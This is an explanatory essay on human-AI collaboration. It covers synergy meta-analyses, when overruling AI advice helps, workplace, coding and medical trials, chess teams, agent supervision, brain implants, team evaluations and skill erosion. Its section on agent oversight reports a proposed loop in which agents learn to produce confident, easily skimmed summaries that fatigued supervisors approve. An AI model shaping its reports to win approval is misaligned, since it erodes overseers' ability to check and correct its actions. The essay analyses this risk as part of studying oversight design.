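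The true gain from AI assistance may be below 0.53, because smaller experiments in the newer analysis reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The synergy figures may be slightly too low, because the researchers compare each team with whichever of the person and the AI scored higher in that experiment, and the higher score is more likely to have benefited from luck. This bias is largest when the person and the AI are about equally good.

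The AI agents may also have misread some papers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a model from another developer do the same. The model agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 per cent of those on full papers, and found no wrong numbers among the extracted results. The researchers acknowledge that these checks were small.

### Which teams do better

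Results differ widely between experiments, and in both analyses more than 90 per cent of the variation reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. An office therefore can't conclude from an average g of −0.35 that its own caseworkers make the AI's results worse.

In the 2024 analysis, the result depended most on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Teams outperformed both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46 for synergy), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone suggests that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it.

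Synergy also depended on the kind of task. It was −0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of answers and 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image, but the second figure is based on 34 effect sizes and could be zero. In the newer analysis, generative AI has not produced synergy on average, which gives little support to hopes, raised by the earlier result, that its skill at creating things would make better teams.

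In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. The newer analysis found more synergy where the two divided the work. Dividing the work is closer to Licklider's idea of partnership than having a person check a finished answer. But experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways, and the researchers tested many such factors without adjusting for false positives.

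### Fake hotel reviews

People can be more accurate with AI than on their own but still less accurate than the AI alone. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) asked people recruited online to read 30 reviews of Chicago hotels and judge whether each writer had really stayed there. According to the 2024 meta-analysis, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. People with the AI would have gained another 4 points by always following its advice.

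The "AI" was a simulation. The researchers fixed its answers so that 22 of every 30 were right, but told participants that it was 90 per cent accurate. They concentrated its errors in very short reviews, where it was right 40 per cent of the time, and in reviews with more than three exclamation marks, where it was right 20 per cent of the time. Some participants saw a note giving these figures whenever such a review came up. The 69 per cent appears to come from this group of about 25 people, because their estimated advantage over unaided participants was centred on 14 points.

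These participants had enough information to do much better. When there are only two possible answers, reversing advice that is right 20 per cent of the time gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. Someone who accepted the AI's advice on the 20 ordinary reviews and reversed it on the ten with a note would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87 per cent. But participants who saw the notes were no more accurate on those ten reviews than anyone else. They improved mainly by following the AI more often on the ordinary ones.

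### When does overruling help?

Some simple algebra shows how good a person's judgement must be. Let a be the share of the AI's right answers that the person overrules, and b the share of its wrong answers that she overrules. If there are two possible answers and she decides last, then:

team accuracy = 0.73(1 − a) + 0.27b

The first part is the right advice she leaves alone, and the second is the wrong advice she corrects. If she never overrules the AI, the result is 0.73. She improves on that only if 0.27b is greater than 0.73a, so b must be more than about 2.7 times a. That is, more than half of the AI answers she overrules must be wrong.

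A person can have some insight into the AI's mistakes and still lower its accuracy. If she overrules 20 per cent of its right answers and 39 per cent of its wrong ones, she is about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. Yet the team's accuracy is 69 per cent, the same as in the experiment. (Many other combinations of a and b also give 69 per cent, so this isn't a measurement of what participants did.)

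The standard rises steeply as the AI improves, because the person has fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to wrongly overrule. At 95 per cent accuracy, b must exceed 19a. The last column of the table applies to someone who wrongly overrules only 2 per cent of the AI's right answers.

| Accuracy of the AI | Mistakes in 1,000 cases | b must exceed | Share of mistakes she must catch to help |
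|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 270 | 2.7a | More than 5% |
| 90% | 100 | 9a | More than 18% |
| 95% | 50 | 19a | More than 38% |
| 98% | 20 | 49a | More than 98% |
| 99% | 10 | 99a | Impossible |

A person who improves an AI's accuracy can reduce the accuracy of a better AI, even if her own skill stays the same. For example, someone who corrects 30 per cent of an AI's mistakes and overrules 2 per cent of its right answers raises accuracy from 90 per cent to 91.2 per cent. If the AI is 95 per cent accurate to begin with, she lowers accuracy to 94.6 per cent. She might learn to overrule a better AI less often, but its remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot.

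The algebra also helps explain why teams do better when the person is the stronger partner. Suppose a caseworker always follows her own opinion when she disagrees with the AI. The team is then as accurate as she is alone, so it outperforms the AI only if she does. A caseworker who is less accurate than the AI can still improve on it, but she has to accept most of its advice and overrule it only when she has an unusually good reason.

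When there are more than two possible answers, a person must also know the right answer when the AI is wrong. Cabrera and colleagues ran the same experiment with pictures of ten kinds of bird. People alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent. The AI confused two kinds of woodpecker that participants could tell apart. When participants saw its answers without a note about this weakness, they trusted it and did worse on woodpeckers than people without AI.

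### Information the AI doesn't have

A caseworker may know things that aren't in the file. For example, a claimant might tell her by phone that the employer who should have supplied a payslip has closed. Suppose the AI decides 950 of 1,000 appeals correctly, and she learns something important by phone in 40 of the 1,000. Because the AI lacked this information, it got 30 of those 40 wrong. If the caseworker reversed the AI's decision in all 40 and left the rest alone, she would correct 30 mistakes and introduce 10, raising accuracy from 95 to 97 per cent. If she could also tell from the calls which 10 decisions were correct and left those alone, accuracy would reach 98 per cent.

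She still has to meet the same condition, but private information makes that possible because it helps her spot the cases where the AI is likely to be wrong. A model that reasons better about the file may not remove these mistakes, and they may make up a growing share of those that remain. But the office could record the calls and give the AI the transcripts. Her advantage would then be limited to things that claimants won't tell a machine or that nobody thinks to write down.

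### What laboratory tasks leave out

In most experiments, the participant and the AI see the same picture or text, so the participant has little information the AI lacks. Participants also get little chance to learn how the AI behaves. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. In a typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and were never told whether their answers were right. Someone who has worked with an AI for a year might be better at judging when to overrule it. Studies that provided feedback reported somewhat more synergy, but none varied feedback while keeping everything else the same.

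An experienced caseworker may not have this advantage, because feedback on appeals is slow. Experiments also provide little evidence about what happens to people's skills after they stop using the AI.

Accuracy scores weight all mistakes equally, but wrongly cutting off a family's rent money does more harm than overpaying someone by a few pounds. Vaccaro and colleagues note in their 2024 analysis that it can be worth keeping people involved if they prevent rare but very harmful errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average. They also excluded tasks that only a person and an AI together can do, because those tasks have no score for either one alone. The analysis therefore omits some of the augmentation Engelbart cared about most, in which better tools make new kinds of work possible.

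### New products at Procter & Gamble

Field experiments come closer to ordinary work. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, a household goods company. Each person spent a day on a real problem from their own part of the business. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Every pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts then scored the quality of the 550 proposals without knowing how each had been produced.

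Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. One person with AI therefore did at least as well as two people without it, and adding a colleague to a person with AI made almost no difference on average. A second person may have helped produce exceptional proposals. About 15 per cent of proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with about 8 per cent from individuals with AI and 6 per cent from individuals without it, though the difference between pairs with AI and individuals with AI could be due to chance.

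Participants began by writing five ideas and choosing one to develop. With AI, their ideas were better, but they picked the best of the five about 37 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for pairs without AI. The improvement in the ideas more than made up for the poorer choices. This fits the difference between creating and deciding in the 2024 meta-analysis, and suggests that the gain would have been larger if people with AI had picked the best idea as often as pairs without it.

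The experiment measures the assistance gain but can't show synergy, because GPT-4 never wrote a proposal by itself. Many participants kept more than three quarters of GPT-4's sentences, so the AI alone might have done nearly as well, or better. Proposals written with AI were more than twice as long as those written without it. Evaluators may have liked the extra detail, although among proposals written without AI, longer ones didn't score higher. A one-day workshop also can't show whether the ideas led to products that people bought.

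### Software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial in which AI made programmers slower. METR, a non-profit in California that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for about five years on average. They listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly chose the ones on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a margin of error from 2 to 39 per cent. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 per cent.

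They knew their software extremely well, so they had a lot of private information and less to gain from advice. Their mistaken belief matters for offices too, because it means asking staff whether an aid helps is a poor substitute for measuring its effect. People don't always err in that direction. At Procter & Gamble, those who used AI were less likely than others to expect their proposal to rank in the top tenth.

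METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4 per cent less, but in both groups the true effect could have been zero. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants held back tasks for the same reason. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. The slowdown found in early 2025 is therefore poor evidence about current tools, but the later trial doesn't give a reliable estimate of the gain either.

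Faster coding also doesn't guarantee a matching increase in finished software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. At the upper end, each release therefore involved more than twice as much coding activity as before.

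One possible explanation is that writing code is only part of the job. Suppose coding takes a third of the time needed for a release, and deciding what to build, testing it and getting colleagues to approve it take the rest. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the number of releases rises by only about 27 per cent. Programmers may also be making more changes that nobody needs. In either case, a company that counts lines of code or completed edits will overestimate its assistance gain.

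### Doctors and patients

Medicine has some of the clearest comparisons with AI alone. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues gave 70 clinicians written cases to diagnose. Those who used conventional resources scored 75 per cent. Others worked with a version of GPT that produced its own opinion, compared it with theirs and explained the differences. They scored 85 per cent if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 per cent if they gave their own first. The AI alone scored 90 per cent. Clinicians clearly did better with the AI than without it, but there was no sign that the teams outperformed the AI alone, though the trial was too small to establish that the AI alone was better.

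The AI's score depends on people having already examined the patient, asked the right questions and written down what seemed relevant. A trial with members of the public suggests how much this matters. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do. Given the full description, the language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than people who used their usual sources, such as a search engine.

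Participants often left out details the model needed, and sometimes ignored a correct suggestion. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But an AI that scores 95 per cent on complete descriptions might do far worse with a real patient who doesn't know which symptoms to mention, so the "AI alone" score in such trials isn't a fair measure of how an AI would perform alone in a clinic.

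### Chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people and computers working together. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which each could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. Kasparov concluded that the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

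In 2005, two American amateurs with three computers won an online chess tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Garry Kasparov attributed their victory to a better process, since they were skilled at directing the programs and comparing the programs' suggestions. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) supports his explanation. It found that skill at ordinary chess was unrelated, or even negatively related, to success in competitions where people play with computers.

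People continued to improve on computers' chess play for some time after computers had overtaken them. In 2006 the chess program Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2. In a 2014 tournament open to both human-computer teams and computers alone, the teams won 53 games and the computers alone won 42, as Kevin Kelly reported in Wired. This is weak evidence of synergy, because the totals depend on how many of each took part. A program playing alone reportedly won a similar tournament in 2017. If so, people probably stopped adding strength in the mid-2010s, about ten years after computers became better than the best human player. That date is approximate, because luck or faster machines can decide a single tournament.

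In correspondence chess, players have days to consider each move and may use computers. Nearly all games between the leading players now end in a draw, which suggests that a person's judgement rarely changes the result.

This is what the algebra of overruling predicts for an AI that hardly ever makes a mistake. But chess players have no information about the position that the computer lacks. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, compares science with chess because both are abstract, yet he thinks human scientists are still better at the unwritten skills of experimenting and at recognising which questions matter. The history of chess is therefore a better guide to appeals that a caseworker can settle from the file than to those in which she has to find information missing from it.

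## Why is it difficult to build AI that works well with people?

A caseworker who has spoken to a claimant may have information that the AI lacks, but she improves on its decisions only if she can tell which ones to change. Appropriate reliance means accepting AI advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Developers have tried to help people do this by having the AI explain its answers or report a confidence level, but neither has worked as well as they hoped.

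### Explanations and confidence scores

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews were favourable and to answer questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. People did better with its advice than alone, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

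Language models can write fluent reasons for wrong answers as well as right ones, so an explanation helps only if the user can tell from it when the answer is wrong. If the drafting aid writes that a claimant earned too much in March and links to the payslip, the caseworker can check that in seconds. If it writes that the claimant's spending suggests undeclared income, she would have to redo the analysis to check it, and a busy person may accept a well-written reason instead.

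Confidence scores have a different weakness. Suppose the AI reports 70 per cent confidence in some appeals and is right about 70 per cent of them. The caseworker knows that about three in ten are wrong, but not which ones. If there are two possible answers, she should still accept the AI's unless she has grounds to be more than 70 per cent sure of the other one. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) also studied confidence scores, with people who used an AI to guess strangers' incomes. The scores helped participants trust the AI more when it was more likely to be right, but did not make their decisions more accurate.

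People may need to learn afterwards whether an AI's advice was right in order to benefit from its explanations. Berger and colleagues split the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis by whether they told participants the correct answers. Teams that had explanations but no such feedback did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.31, with a margin of error from −0.48 to −0.11). For teams that had both, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30, from −0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Explanations may help more with feedback because people can learn which kinds of explanation tend to accompany mistakes.

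The positive figure is uncertain, because its margin of error includes zero and it comes from only 24 effect sizes. Only 10 of the 74 papers included experiments with feedback, and those experiments may have differed from the others in other ways. Even so, feedback is easy enough to try. The benefits office could have caseworkers practise on closed appeals and show them the tribunal's final ruling after each one, so they wouldn't have to wait months for it.

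One way to avoid the reliance problem is to have the person and the AI make independent judgements and combine them with a formula. Berger and colleagues note that synergy is well documented in this arrangement. The caseworker would decide without seeing the AI's answer, but she would have to work through every file, and the formula would make the final decision.

### Predictable mistakes

Feedback can teach a person when to trust an AI only if the AI's mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose the benefits office can choose between two models. The first decides 90 of every 100 appeals correctly, and its mistakes have no visible pattern. The second decides 88 correctly, getting all 80 appeals from employees right but only 8 of the 20 from self-employed people. The caseworker alone decides 80 per cent of each kind correctly.

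With the first model, her best option is to accept every decision, so the team gets 90 right. With the second, she can accept the decisions about employees and make the other 20 herself. She gets 16 of those right, which brings the team's total to 96, even though the second model is less accurate on its own.

In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2021) made the general argument that a more accurate AI does not always make for a better team. In their model, a person either accepts the AI's recommendation or spends time solving the problem herself. The team's utility rises with correct decisions and falls with mistakes and the time she spends. Standard training aims to improve the AI on every case, including those the person would redo anyway. Training it for the team's utility instead can make it more reliable on the cases she would leave to it, but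 less reliable on the others. On real data from fields such as lending, this sometimes raised expected utility while lowering the AI's own accuracy.

Kulveit and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues as empirical evidence that people struggle to predict complex models. However, Bansal and colleagues represented the person with a formula that assumed they would use the AI's confidence sensibly. Their results show that the most accurate AI can work less well with a person than a less accurate one, but not how often this happens in real offices.

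An earlier experiment by the same group did involve people. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) found that a more accurate version of an AI could make a team perform worse if it introduced mistakes where users had learned to trust the old version. To address this, the group penalised new mistakes during training, which can reduce accuracy somewhat. An office that rents its model can't retrain it this way, but it can run each new version on old appeals before switching and warn caseworkers about any new kinds of error.

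### Asking before answering

A caseworker who asks an AI drafting aid for "a letter to Mr Khan about his appeal" may want to tell him the result or request a document. A good assistant would ask which she means. If answering takes her one minute and correcting a letter written on the wrong assumption takes ten, the aid should ask whenever the chance of guessing wrong is above one in ten.

Common training methods discourage AI models from asking clarifying questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward a model for replies that people are likely to prefer. If people judge one reply at a time, a finished letter usually looks more helpful than a question about the letter, even when the question would lead to a better letter sooner.

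Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, rewarded a model for how the whole conversation turned out. For each possible reply, a second language model plays the user, with a goal that the first model can't see, and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reward is the average result over these imagined futures:

reward for a reply = average of (task success − length penalty + interactivity score)

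Task success might mean a correct answer to a maths problem. The length penalty is based on how much the user has to read and write, so that the model doesn't ask too many questions. Another language model gives the interactivity score.

They trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and compared it with the original and with a version told to ask questions. The last column gives results for one of their four trained versions.

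| Task with a simulated user | Original model | With instructions to ask | Trained on whole conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a document (similarity to a target text, out of 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Writing code (problems solved) | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Hard maths (problems solved) | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Instructions alone helped a little but made the model ask some needless questions. Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5 per cent over the best alternative, though the gains in the table are between 1.8 and 4 points. The interactivity score for document editing doubled from 46 to 92, but this is less informative because the training rewarded interactivity directly.

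The trial with real people is better evidence. Wu and colleagues had 201 online workers write documents with an AI assistant. Those who used the new model were 17.6 per cent more satisfied and took 10.4 per cent less time, so asking more questions can save time overall. But the simulated user in the editing task was given a finished article as its goal, whereas people often don't know what they want to write until they have started. Engelbart's architect, for instance, learned from a drawing that a window would dazzle drivers.

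### Agents that work too fast to follow

In a conversation, an AI works at its user's pace, but an agent can take dozens of steps before anyone replies. Suppose the benefits office's agent closes 200 appeals a day and takes 15 steps on each, such as opening a record or sending a letter. A supervisor with seven hours to review all 3,000 steps has 8.4 seconds for each. She also has to remember what the agent is trying to do and what it has already done in that case.

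In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing an agent by approving its actions weakens the abilities that oversight depends on. An agent that keeps asking for permission causes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. Users also lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening and what it implies. In studies the paper reviews, experienced programmers trusted an agent's plan to describe what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

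Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the effect of passive supervision in a simulated navigation task. Some participants made the decisions themselves, while others had different amounts of help from an expert system. When the system failed, people who had left the decisions to it were less aware of the situation and took longer to decide. People who had kept some of the decisions had a smaller loss of awareness. This suggests that supervision is difficult because people are watching instead of acting, as well as because there is so much to watch.

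Mitchell and colleagues propose reserving people's attention for actions that matter. If the supervisor has to approve only the 5 per cent of steps that release money or refuse a claim, she has 150 to review and almost three minutes for each. The agent can present related steps together, and software can check sums and dates before she sees them. Managers can plant errors to test whether supervisors are still paying attention, and move those who stop catching them to other work.

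Another of their proposals is to make people record their own view before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that designs of this kind led people to accept wrong advice less often, but participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. Recording a view first also may not make the final decision more accurate. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who gave their diagnosis first did no better than those who saw the AI's first.

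The proposals as a whole have not been tested on agents. Limiting approvals requires someone to know in advance which steps are consequential, but Mitchell and colleagues say nobody can list every way a flexible agent might fail. Measuring supervisors' attention is also a form of workplace surveillance.

Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as evidence of good work, tired supervisors will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and later versions of the agent may produce more of them. The risk is plausible, but they cite no measurement of the whole loop.

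### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) argues that fingers aren't the main limit on how fast people can communicate with computers. Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, disagrees. He has said that people have "a bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow, and some people think a faster connection between brain and computer would let people keep up.

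They measure behaviour in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. A fast typist writes two words a second, with about five characters per word. English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit, so the typist's output is:

2 words × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits a second

How hard a typist hits a key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in very different activities. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded take in about 12 bits a second while inspecting it, and a leading player of the video game StarCraft produces about 10. Inspecting the cube takes about as long as turning it, though it should be much faster if the hands were the bottleneck. The eyes and other senses, by contrast, gather around a billion bits a second.

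The figure of 10 bits a second is approximate. Rates in the study's table range from about 5 to 50, and its two estimates for spoken language are 13 and 39. The low rate also applies only to choices that matter to the task. Neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the finding "airtight" for conscious tasks, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), but he noted that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle accepts a limit of less than 50 bits a second for perception and behaviour, although his company makes implants.

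*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains how a few choices can produce rich behaviour. Someone solving a puzzle cube may choose only a few turns each second, while trained movements, touch and the cube's mechanism handle the details. Similarly, a short sentence can convey a lot to a listener who shares the speaker's knowledge. This account treats thinking as embodied and socially embedded, and it suggests that a brain without its usual body would not simply run faster.

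A person giving instructions at 10 bits a second can choose among about 1,000 equally likely options every second, which is enough to direct a machine that already understands the situation. Checking the results is harder. If an agent writes 50 words a second and a person reads four, the person needs 12.5 minutes to read one minute of its output. Better summaries and fewer requests for approval would help more than a faster way of sending instructions.

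### What implants can do

Brain-computer interfaces record or stimulate nerve cells, and they most clearly help people who have lost an ability. Zheng and Meister cite an implant that let a paralysed man write 90 characters a minute by imagining handwriting, which they put at 1.5 bits a second. A later implant decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits a second by the calculation used for typists, but it got roughly a quarter of the words wrong with a large vocabulary. In 2024 Card and colleagues reported an implant that got 97.5 per cent of words right for a man with motor neurone disease. He conversed at about 32 words a minute, compared with about 160 for a speaker giving a presentation.

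Neuralink says that in 2024 its first user reached 8 bits a second on a simple task, choosing squares on a screen with a cursor, and was trying to beat its engineers, who used a mouse. Newer implants may do better, but these results restore or approach ordinary abilities rather than exceed them.

In 2025 Holz and colleagues reported that an implant under the retina meaningfully improved vision in 26 of 32 people with a common form of age-related blindness who completed a year's follow-up. Zheng and Meister were too pessimistic in calling retinal implants "altogether unsuccessful", but the software they recommended, which describes a scene aloud, is still safer and cheaper because it requires no surgery.

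More electrodes can make such devices more accurate, but Jiang argues that communication will not speed up in proportion. A speech implant has to distinguish words that the user means to say from words she is reading silently, imagining or holding back. As implants pick up more of these unintended words, she has to spend time selecting and confirming the ones she means to say. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" can get past the limit on conscious thought. However, nobody has measured how fast people think before they express their thoughts, so the limit on implants is a prediction.

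Most research on extending people's abilities does not involve brain implants. *15 Years of Augmented Human(s) Research* (Villa and El Ali, 2026) found that the main topics at one of the field's conferences included touch, wearable sensors and eye tracking.

### Why team tests cost more

Developers can remove these obstacles only if they can tell when they have made progress. Testing an AI alone takes much less work than testing it with people. A solo benchmark is a set of questions with an answer key. Once it exists, a developer can run a new model on it overnight and compare the score with last month's.

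Evaluating how well people and an AI work together takes a lot of people's time. Suppose the benefits office wants to know whether an aid raises caseworkers' accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent. It needs about 600 decisions with the aid and 600 without to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that gain. At 20 minutes each, those 1,200 decisions take 400 hours. The office also needs new appeals or new caseworkers for the next test, because people remember cases they have seen. The developer may have replaced the model by the time the office finishes.

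In *AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argue that this cost is worth paying. They call for "centaur evaluations", which measure a team's result and treat the person and the AI as two of the inputs that produce it. A researcher can vary one input at random, such as the model, and measure its effect on the result. Haupt and Brynjolfsson also suggest using online workers and holding permanent competitions, so that developers compete to make people perform better.

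Testing people and AI as a team can show how different ways of using the AI affect the result, which testing the AI alone can't. Kulveit and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and Chan (2024) in which people used a language model for creative writing. When the model commented on their drafts, non-experts came closer to experts' quality. When it wrote the drafts, experts did worse because they stayed too close to its text.

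To limit the cost, Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of testing. Developers would screen every model with cheap benchmarks that test the model alone. They would then use simulated users to try out designs for working together. Real participants would test systems close to release, or set a baseline in a new field. The tests would measure people's understanding, workload and sense of control as well as the quality of the result. Kulveit and colleagues point out that medicine already has an industry that recruits people for trials, and that the LMArena leaderboard relies on volunteers to compare chatbots. LMArena is an encouraging sign that testing with people can be affordable, but its volunteers mostly judge which of two replies they prefer, which is much quicker than doing a job with each model.

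Simulated users are the weakest part of the plan. Kulveit and colleagues concede that these simulations probably leave out much of people's bias, tiredness and emotion, and represent too narrow a range of users. The medical trial by Bean and colleagues supports this concern, because conversations with simulated patients did not predict how badly real participants would do with the same models. Kulveit and colleagues reply that developers should use simulations only for early screening, and that wider use would give researchers a reason to improve them. That is reasonable if developers go on to test with people, but a developer in a hurry may stop before then.

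### Two attempts at better tests

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests AI, both alone and with human help, on 322 jobs that clients had paid for on the freelance website Upwork. Experienced freelancers turned each job into 5 to 20 requirements, then judged whether the AI's work met each one and explained why. Real jobs make a more convincing test than invented puzzles, but *UpBench* uses simple, well-defined ones with fixed prices, so it leaves out much of the work where people and AI have to settle the goal together.

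In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026) designed programming tasks that neither people nor AI should be able to do well alone. They made the tasks hard for AI by using vague requirements, diagrams and poorly documented old code, and slow for people by adding repetitive work and unfamiliar tools. They kept a type of task only if a standard model solved at most 5 per cent of its examples and no leading model solved more than 10 per cent.

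Forty-five students and recent graduates each attempted two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, with an hour per task. They solved 17 of 90 alone (18.9 per cent) and 28 of 90 with the AI (31.1 per cent). The AI alone solved 3 of 450 (0.7 per cent). The gain was largest on the hardest tasks, where people solved 2 of 30 alone and 7 of 30 with the AI. About half of the participants said they adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI had suggested.

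This counts as synergy, but Luo and colleagues chose the tasks because AI failed at them, so the result can't show how often synergy occurs in ordinary programming. The result fits the earlier finding that teams do best when the person is the stronger partner. The 12-point gain from assistance is more informative, and it was unlikely to be due to chance.

The models date from July 2025, and Luo and colleagues expect later ones to solve some of the tasks without help. The researchers would then have to find new tasks and recruit people again, whereas updating a benchmark that tests models alone would only require writing harder questions.

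## Does working with AI build or erode human skill?

Testing people and AI as a team shows what they can do together, but not retained skill, which is what the person could still do alone after a year of working that way. Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, drew the same distinction between effects *with* a technology, which last while people use it, and effects *of* a technology, which remain when they work without it. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* illustrates the distinction with a pianist, who may keep better time while a metronome is ticking or may have a better sense of rhythm afterwards.

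Suppose a caseworker in the benefits office decides 80 of every 100 appeals correctly alone and 86 with the drafting aid. A year later the aid fails for a week. She might now get 84 right alone, because she has learned from the regulations it cited, or 74, because she has stopped reading the regulations herself. With the aid working, she might score 86 in either case. If the office measured only her assistance gain, the aid would look more valuable in the second case, where the gain has doubled from 6 to 12 because she has become worse at deciding appeals alone.

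Losing a skill does not always matter. Few accountants can add a long column of figures as fast as a Victorian clerk, and few need to. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, points out that this holds only if the tool is available and reliable. If an AI makes mistakes, someone has to notice them, which takes much the same expertise as doing the work. A caseworker who has forgotten the regulations will catch fewer of the AI's errors, and she can't properly explain to a claimant a decision she doesn't understand.

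### Pupils and programmers

The best-known trial, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), compared three ways of practising mathematics at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4. A third used GPT Tutor, which drew on material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers.

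GPT Base raised pupils' practice grades by 48 per cent compared with the textbook group, but in an exam without AI their grades were 17 per cent lower than that group's. Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had used the chatbot as a "crutch". GPT Tutor raised practice grades by 127 per cent and largely removed the harm, but its users did only about as well in the exam as the textbook group. Practice grades were therefore a very poor guide to what either group of chatbot users had learned. The trial can't isolate the effect of GPT Tutor's hints, because GPT Tutor also had the teachers' material.

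Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar test with 52 programmers for Anthropic, which sells AI for programming. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score, though Anthropic describes it as 17 per cent. Those with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill that a person supervising an AI programmer most needs.

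The researchers watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the AI users by what they had done. Anthropic reports these results:

| How the programmer used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |
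| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

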